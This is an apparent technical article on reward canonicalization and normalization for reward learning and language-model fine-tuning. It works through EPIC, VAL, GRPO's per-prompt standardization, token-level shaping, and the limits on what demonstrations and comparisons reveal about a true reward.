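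The DPO form also has a negative average under the reference model, −0.43 in the example. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that this average is always −β times the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one. The paper uses this to explain why DPO rewards can fall during training even for the answers people preferred. The gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected answers can grow at the same time, so the fall does not mean that the model has learned the preferences badly.

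Other methods fix the offset differently. *PITA* (2025) subtracts the score of the answer that a given policy produces when it always picks the most likely next token. Earlier work subtracted the score of a human-written answer. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with its percentile among the reference model's answers to the same prompt, so that the scores of those answers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves these percentiles unchanged, so the method also discards how much better one answer is than another.

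### Subtracting a mean for each prompt

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, canonicalizes scores during training. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get that answer's advantage. The mean replaces a separately trained value function.

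Subtracting the group's mean score from each answer's score does not change the direction of the expected update. Each answer changes the model in proportion to its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. That gradient averages zero over the model's own answers, because their probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting the same number from every score therefore leaves the expected update unchanged, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows in its appendix. The group's mean includes the answer's own score, but with G answers this only multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G for every prompt.

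Subtracting the mean score reduces noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose two answers score 7 and 5, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The derivative of the expected score with respect to the log-odds of the first answer is 0.5. An estimate from one sampled answer is 3.5 if the model gives the first answer and −2.5 if it gives the second. Subtracting the mean of 6 changes the scores to 1 and −1, and the estimate is then 0.5 for either answer.

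### Dividing by a standard deviation for each prompt

Without a KL penalty, multiplying the whole reward function by one positive factor is harmless. But the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt, so dividing by it changes how much each prompt counts. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and the model is right with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.1 at p = 0.99. After the division, an extra percentage point of accuracy counts about five times as much on the easier prompt. Very hard prompts get extra weight in the same way, and Liu and colleagues call this effect a difficulty bias.

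*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives what the division optimizes when groups are large: the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, instead of the average of p. Both are highest when the model solves every prompt, but they can rank imperfect policies differently:

| | Accuracy on prompt 1 | Accuracy on prompt 2 | Average accuracy | Average of 2 arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
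| Policy A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 2.14 |
| Policy B | 99% | 50% | 74.5% | 2.26 |

Dividing rewards by a separate standard deviation for each prompt can change the ranking of policies, which a canonicalization must not do. The best policy would stay the same if the model could learn each prompt separately. In practice, all prompts share one network, so improving on some can reduce accuracy on others.

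Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts the model nearly always gets right or wrong, but they still count for little. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) finds that GRPO gives these prompts vanishing weight. Without the division, the derivative of accuracy p with respect to the log-odds of a right answer is p(1 − p), which is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. With the division, it is √(p(1 − p)), and the ratio is about 5.

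With a KL penalty, the division changes even the best policy for a single prompt. Dividing the scores by a standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it, so the strength of the penalty varies by prompt. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that when β is large, standardized rewards move the best policy about equally far from the initial one on every prompt. With raw rewards, the KL divergence would be 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99.

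The division can also remove the strength of a preference. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per prompt, only the sign of the score difference remains. Two scores that differ by 2 become (1, −1), and so do two that differ by 0.02. If the scores come from a noisy reward model, the smaller difference may be only noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers with such a reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

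Other evidence that the division matters in practice is weak. Liu and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, kept incorrect answers to mathematics problems much shorter than GRPO did, without losing accuracy. But Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each answer's loss by its length, and that change probably explains the shorter answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, compared with 0.526 for standard GRPO, a gap no larger than the variation between runs.

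The division is still used, for example in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), and may be a reasonable way to choose step sizes. But it is the wrong way to remove scale from a reward, because the differences in spread between prompts carry information. Bradley–Terry scores are more spread out where people's preferences are clearer, and a right-or-wrong score makes every solved problem count the same. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) tests a safer alternative, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which leaves the relative weights of the prompts within that batch unchanged.

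### Shaping between tokens

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) describe a token-level process in which a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the state, so it is deterministic. S'-redistribution can therefore change only the rewards of impossible transitions, which leaves shaping as the main ambiguity.

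Rewards are usually undiscounted, so shaping adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) to each token's reward. Over a whole answer, these additions sum to −Φ(x), the prompt offset, if Φ is zero for every finished answer. The paper's definition of equivalence omits this condition, although its main theorem sets the value of finished answers to zero. Without the condition, a potential of 3 on the second finished answer would change the scores from (2, 0) to (2, 3) and reverse the preference.

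Shaping can therefore move reward freely between the tokens of an answer. Suppose the two answers with scores (2, 0) have three tokens each and differ in the first, which determines the other two. A reward model that scores finished answers gives the tokens of the first answer rewards (0, 0, 2) and those of the second (0, 0, 0). The DPO form gives (0.57, 0, 0) for the first answer and (−1.43, 0, 0) for the second. It puts the whole difference on the token where the answers diverge, because it shapes the original reward with the optimal value function under the KL penalty. VAL uses the value function of a fixed policy instead.

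Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. They changed the salary to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position, and the DPO rewards of a 2.8-billion-parameter model changed mainly at the altered words. This is one example judged by eye, and it does not show that the people who compared whole answers objected to those words, since an equivalent reward puts the whole amount on the last token.

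### Why EPIC does not fit text

EPIC draws S and S' independently, but when states are texts, S' can follow S only if it is S plus one more token. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens and answers of up to three tokens, one prompt has 1,111 possible prefixes (counting the prompt itself and the finished answers), and S' can follow S in only about one in 1,100 pairs. With a real vocabulary and answers of ordinary length, almost no pairs would meet this condition. EPIC would have to average rewards for transitions between unrelated texts, which a text reward model is not built to score.

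Treating the reward as a function of S' alone avoids these jumps but doesn't remove shaping from text rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* uses the fact that EPIC's canonical form then equals the original reward minus a constant, which is convenient for robot tasks with a goal state. In text, however, S' contains S, so one can also write any shaped token reward as a function of S' alone, and EPIC would leave all of the shaping in place. Writing the reward as a function of the prefix and the next token doesn't work either, because the average potential of the next state then depends on the prefix and no longer cancels.

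VAL fits better because the dynamics are known exactly. With the reference model as the fixed policy, the value of a prefix is the average score of the answers the model would write from there, and the canonical reward of a token is the change in this average when the token is added. Estimating these values takes many samples, about 6,000 continuations for one 300-token answer at 20 per prefix. For whole answers, it is enough to subtract each prompt's mean score under the reference model and compare the centred scores using one overall scale.

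### No published comparisons of text reward models

Searches of arXiv found no study from 2025 or 2026 that applies EPIC, STARC or another shaping-invariant distance to reward models for text. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends such distances for offline evaluation when data with true rewards are available. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* mentions benchmarks for language reward models and warns that shaping can affect evaluations of rewards, but does not test any language reward models.

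The closest application to language models is in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), which measures the EPIC distance between the true reward and vision-language reward models. Fine-tuning reduced this distance in every environment tested. The environments are control tasks, such as reaching for a target, so the result provides little evidence about rewards for written answers.

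The gap may exist partly because a common test of text reward models, the share of answer pairs that a model ranks as people do, is already unaffected by offsets and scale. But the test ignores the size of the differences. If one model scores a pair of answers 2 and 0 and another scores them 0.02 and 0, both rank the pair the same way. Yet with β = 1 and answers that are equally likely before training, a policy trained on the first model gives the better answer 88% of the time, and one trained on the second only 50.5%.

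## What removing shaping and scale leaves undetermined

A canonicalization picks one reward from a class, but the user must decide which rewards belong in the class. A user who needs only the best policy could accept a larger class than EPIC or VAL uses. A change in the discount factor can make either method's class wrong, and a change in the dynamics can also make VAL's class wrong. When a reward is learned, the data may not determine which class the true reward is in. The examples below were again calculated by hand.

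### The same best option but a different order

Suppose an agent chooses once among three options, worth (2, 1, 0) under one reward and (2, 0, 1) under another. The first option is best under both rewards. Subtracting the mean gives (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0), whose correlation is 1/2, so their Pearson distance is √(0.5/2) = 0.5.

This distance matters if training may stop early. Under the second reward, always taking the third option and tossing a coin between the first two both earn 1. Under the first reward, the third option earns 0 and the coin toss earns 1.5. An agent training on the second reward could therefore switch from the coin toss to the third option and lose 1.5 under the first reward, which is three quarters of that reward's range. An agent that finished training would lose nothing.

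Rewards with the same best option can be further apart than unrelated ones. The distance between (1, 0.99, 0) and (1, 0, 0.99) is nearly 0.87, and with many options the distance can approach 1. Skalse and Abate prove that every environment has rewards with the same optimal policies but different rankings of policies, unless the environment has only one state and two actions.

In the paper that introduced S'-redistribution, Skalse and colleagues describe all the rewards that share a given set of optimal policies. Any function Ψ of the state can be the optimal value function of such a reward. In each state s, the expected reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state must equal Ψ(s) for every optimal action and be less than Ψ(s), by any amount, for every other action. With Ψ = 0, the rewards that share R1's optimal policy give 0 for moving to y or staying there and any negative numbers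 for the other two moves. Keeping R1's ordering of all policies also fixes the ratio between those two negative numbers.

This larger class is not a shifted copy of a linear subspace. It contains (2, 1, 0) but not its negative, which makes the third option best, and the same is true after any offset. A linear rule that gave all rewards favouring the first option the same form would have to send their differences to zero. These differences include

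- (3, 0, 0) − (2, 0, 0) = (1, 0, 0),
- (2, 1, 0) − (2, 0, 1) = (0, 1, −1),
- (3, 1, 1) − (2, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1).

Every reward for three options is a combination of these three, so the rule would send all rewards to zero.

A nonlinear rule can still pick a representative, for example by giving 0 to optimal actions and −1 to all others. But this rule requires solving for the optimal policy first, and its output changes abruptly wherever two actions tie. It gives (2, 1.999, 0) and (1.999, 2, 0) different forms, but gives (2, 1.999, 0) and (2, −100, 0) the same one. Normalization also changes abruptly, but only at rewards that make all policies equally good.

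### What each kind of data determines

In the same paper, Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to a reward cannot be detected from different kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts. A noisily rational agent in the table takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage under the optimal policy and β is a known constant. The same changes are undetectable with an agent that maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus. In noisy comparisons, people choose between two paths according to the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the paths' returns. The table assumes that the agent can reach every state.

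| Data | Changes the data cannot detect | Is the policy order determined? |
|---|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the optimal policies | Usually not |
| Policy of a noisily rational agent | Shaping and S'-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and changes on impossible transitions | Yes |
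| Noisy comparisons of parts of episodes | Changes on impossible transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of episodes | Scaling and changes on impossible transitions, and in some environments any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero | Not always |

A noisily rational agent reveals more than a perfect one because how often it makes each mistake shows how much reward that mistake loses. In the two-state process with β = 1, an agent with reward R1 goes to y with probability 0.73 from either state. The log of 0.73/0.27 is 1, so going to x must be worth 1 less than going to y. This gives the reward (−1, 0, −1, 0), which is VAL's canonical form when π is the best policy. A perfect agent always goes to y, which shows only that going to x is worse.

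Noisy comparisons can contain more information than error-free ones. Suppose that episodes last one step, and that an agent can choose a certain reward of 1 or a gamble that gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is better on average. If the 3 became 1.5, all error-free comparisons between outcomes would stay the same, but the certain reward would be better. Canonicalization can't remove this ambiguity, because the two reward functions differ by more than shaping, redistribution and scale.

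Comparisons between short parts of episodes can reveal shaping. If people compare one step of staying in y with one step of staying in x, they prefer y 73% of the time under R1 but only 27% under its shaped version R2. Canonicalization removes this difference, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Comparisons of whole episodes also reveal differences in potential between starting states, unless both episodes in every pair start in the same state, as with two answers to one prompt.

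VAL removes all the ambiguity that noisily rational demonstrations leave, but EPIC removes only the shaping. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* notes that S'-redistribution of any reward can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. Two learners could therefore fit the demonstrations perfectly and return rewards that have the same policy order but are almost as far apart as possible under EPIC. Such a large distance would not show that either learner had failed in the environment where the agent was observed.

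### A different discount factor

Shaping cancels only if the shaping term uses the same discount factor as the agent. R2 was made from R1 with γ = 0.5 and Φ(y) = 4, and the EPIC distance between them is 0 at γ = 0.5. The table repeats the calculation for R2 at γ = 0.9. The distributions are uniform, so the average rewards are still m(x) = 1.5, m(y) = −2.5 and M = −0.5.

| Move | R2 | 0.9m(s') | −m(s) | −0.9M | Canonical form |
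|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xx | 0 | 1.35 | −1.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| xy | 3 | −2.25 | −1.5 | 0.45 | −0.3 |
| yx | −4 | 1.35 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| yy | −1 | −2.25 | 2.5 | 0.45 | −0.3 |

The canonical form of R1 is still (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The form of R2 is −0.6 times this, so the correlation is −1 and the EPIC distance is 1.

To see where the −0.6 comes from, split the shaping term that separates R2 from R1:

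0.5Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s)] − 0.4Φ(s').

The bracket is a valid shaping term at γ = 0.9, so it has no effect on the ranking. For every arrival in y, R1 gives 1 and the rest deducts 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which leaves −0.6. An agent with reward R2 and γ = 0.9 should therefore go to x and stay there. VAL also gives a distance of 1, as does any other linear rule that removes shaping at γ = 0.9 and does not map R1 to zero.

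At a general discount factor γ, R2 is equivalent to a reward of 1 − 4(γ − 0.5) for arriving in y. Its distance from R1 therefore stays at 0 until γ reaches 0.75 and then jumps to 1. A larger potential would bring the jump closer to γ = 0.5. If the discount factor increases by δ, the ranking reverses when Φ(y) is greater than 1/δ, so an increase of 0.01 reverses it only if the potential is above 100.

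Canonicalizing at γ = 0.5 before using the reward at γ = 0.9 doesn't solve the problem, because R1 and R2 become the same reward, (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). At γ = 0.9, that reward is right if the true reward is R1 and exactly wrong if it is R2.

More data can supply that information. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments, and the two-state process shows how well this can work. Suppose we observe the same noisily rational agent at γ = 0.5 and at γ = 0.9, and that two rewards fit both sets of observations. On possible moves, their difference must be a shaping term at both discount factors, with potentials Φ and Ψ:

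0.5Φ(s') − Φ(s) = 0.9Ψ(s') − Ψ(s).

For the two moves that stay in the same state, this gives Ψ = 5Φ. Substituting this into the equation for the move from x to y gives Φ(x) = Φ(y). The two rewards can therefore differ only by a constant, which is harmless at any discount factor.

### Different dynamics

VAL merges R1 with the version that gives 9 instead of 1 for the impossible transition (x, stay, y). As shown earlier, the two rewards favour different actions once "stay" in x takes the agent to y one time in five. The size of the slip needed depends on the value given to that transition. Suppose the slip has probability ε and the transition is worth v. Going to y at once still earns 2 from x. Waiting in x for a slip and then staying in y earns

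ε(v + 1)/(0.5 + 0.5ε),

which is greater than 2 exactly when v is greater than 1/ε. For a slip of one in five, any value above 5 is enough, and for one in a thousand, any value above 1,000.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for any reward and any two sets of dynamics. For each action whose outcomes differ between the two, S'-redistribution under the first set can produce any expected reward under the second. If the outcomes of every action differ, the policy order under the second set can be anything.

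The misleading rewards don't need to be large if the dynamics change a lot. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* describes a grid in which "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three actions slip in the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for moving right or diagonally right, −1 for moving left or diagonally left, and 0 for moving straight up or down. Another gives −1 for moving straight right, 2 for each rightward diagonal, the opposite values for leftward moves, and 0 for moving straight up or down. On the slippery grid, both rewards make "right" worth 1 on average, "left" worth −1, and "up" and "down" worth 0. Without slipping, the second reward makes "right" worth −1 and "left" worth 1, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders.

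Allowing only rewards that depend on the state and action would rule out redistribution, but shaping can cause a similar problem. In the two-state process, let R1 be 1 for "switch" in x and "stay" in y, and 0 for the other two actions. Shaping with Φ(y) = −12 under the original dynamics changes the rewards to −5 for switching in x, 0 for staying in x, 12 for switching in y and 7 for staying in y. The original and shaped rewards rank all policies identically under those dynamics, but not if "stay" in x slips to y one time in five. Switching from x at once then earns 2 under both rewards, while waiting in x for a slip earns 2.33 under the shaped reward and 0.33 under the original.

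EPIC distinguishes between the rewards in each of these pairs, but a learner can't use it to identify the true reward if all the demonstrations come from the old environment.

### When the learner's assumptions are wrong

Methods that infer rewards from behaviour must assume a discount factor and dynamics, which may differ from those the observed agent uses. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* analyses such mistakes using a STARC distance, half the L2 distance between normalized minimal forms. It calls a learner's model of behaviour ε-robust to a mistake if every reward the learner could infer is within ε of the true one, and if the model leaves no ambiguity larger than ε when it is correct.

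Theorem 4 of the paper shows that if shaping doesn't change behaviour in a model, as in the optimal and noisily rational models above, then any error in the assumed discount factor means the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The only condition is that, in at least one state, the agent's actions affect where it goes next. The result holds whichever discount factor the distance uses. Theorem 5 proves the same for models in which S'-redistribution doesn't change behaviour when the assumed dynamics are wrong, even if they are wrong for only one action in one state.

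In the two-state process, suppose a noisily rational agent discounts at 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.5. The agent's true reward could be R1 or (0, −2.6, 4, 1.4), which is R1 shaped at 0.9 with Φ(y) = −4. The agent behaves identically under both, so the learner infers the same reward for both. At a discount factor of 0.5, the two rewards are at distance 1, so by the triangle inequality the inferred reward is at least 0.5 from one of them.

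By the paper's formula, rewards at a distance of 0.5 have a correlation of 0.5, although the paper describes them as nearly perpendicular. In this example, the inferred reward can reach the bound of 0.5 only if it makes all policies equally good. Any other inferred reward is at least 0.71 from one of the two possibilities.

Theorem 3 concerns small errors in the observed policy, such as those from limited data. If the policy changes continuously with the reward, no error is small enough to guarantee a distance below 1. For example, a noisily rational agent with reward 0.01 × R1 goes to y with probability 0.5025, and one with the opposite reward does so with probability 0.4975. After 10,000 observed choices in a state, the standard error of the frequency is 0.005, as large as the difference between the two probabilities.

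Fixing the size of the canonical form ensures that a small enough error in the policy keeps the distance within any given tolerance, because rewards from different classes with canonical forms of that size never produce the same noisily rational policy. The proof relies on the set of canonical forms of a fixed size being closed and bounded, and it doesn't establish how small the error must be. Setting a minimum size for the reward itself would not help, because shaping both rewards with Φ(y) = 4 makes them large without changing the behaviour.

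Some mistakes about the agent's behaviour are harmless. If the learner uses the noisily rational model and assumes β = 2 for an agent with β = 1, it infers half the true reward, and normalization removes the difference. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only mistake for which this model always recovers the exact order of policies. If only the optimal policies matter, the model also works for any agent that tries every action and takes the best ones most often. A model that assumes perfect behaviour is not robust to any mistake.

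Their longer paper, from November 2024, shows that any change in the discount factor causes the same problem as the changed dynamics described earlier. After such a change, the rewards a learner can't distinguish may be at the maximum distance from each other, even if its model is correct. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* concludes that guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people's preferences may be "prohibitively difficult".

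These are worst-case results. In the two-state examples, a discount error of 0.01 reverses the order only if the potential is over 100 times as large as the reward for reaching y. A user with good reason to believe that the true reward is not heavily shaped can exclude such cases, and the paper suggests restricting the set of possible rewards in this way. But the assumption has to come from outside the data, and a restriction that excludes the true reward causes its own errors. Estimates of how strongly people discount the future also vary widely, so an error in the assumed discount factor could be much larger than 0.01.

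### Errors where there are no data

Canonicalization doesn't correct a wrong reward. Because it is linear, the canonical form of a learned reward is the canonical form of the true reward plus that of the error. Canonicalization removes only the part of the error that consists of shaping or, for VAL, shaping and redistribution.

Suppose a network learns R1 from an agent that never moves from y to x. The network is right on the other three moves but gives 5 instead of 0 for the unseen one. VAL with a uniform policy gives

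| Move | True reward | Learned reward | VAL form, true | VAL form, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xx | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.125 |
| xy | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| yx | 0 | 5 | −0.5 | 1.375 |
| yy | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.375 |

The learned form correctly describes the learned reward, under which the agent should switch forever. The single error changes all four canonical values, even for moves where the network was right, because the value function includes future reward from the unseen move. With equal weight on the four moves, the distance between the two rewards is 0.74.

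That distance shows that something is wrong, but computing it requires the true reward for the unseen move. A user with only the recorded data could assume a value for that reward, but the canonical form would then depend on the assumption. The Mirage reward showed a similar problem with coverage distributions that rarely reach the place where a reward is wrong.

Demonstrations by a perfect agent leave the reward especially undetermined, because such an agent may never visit many of the states it could reach. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in those unvisited states can be almost anything, as long as going there does not become better than what the agent actually did. They note that if the reward is later used in an environment where the agent reaches mostly different states, the result will depend mainly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.
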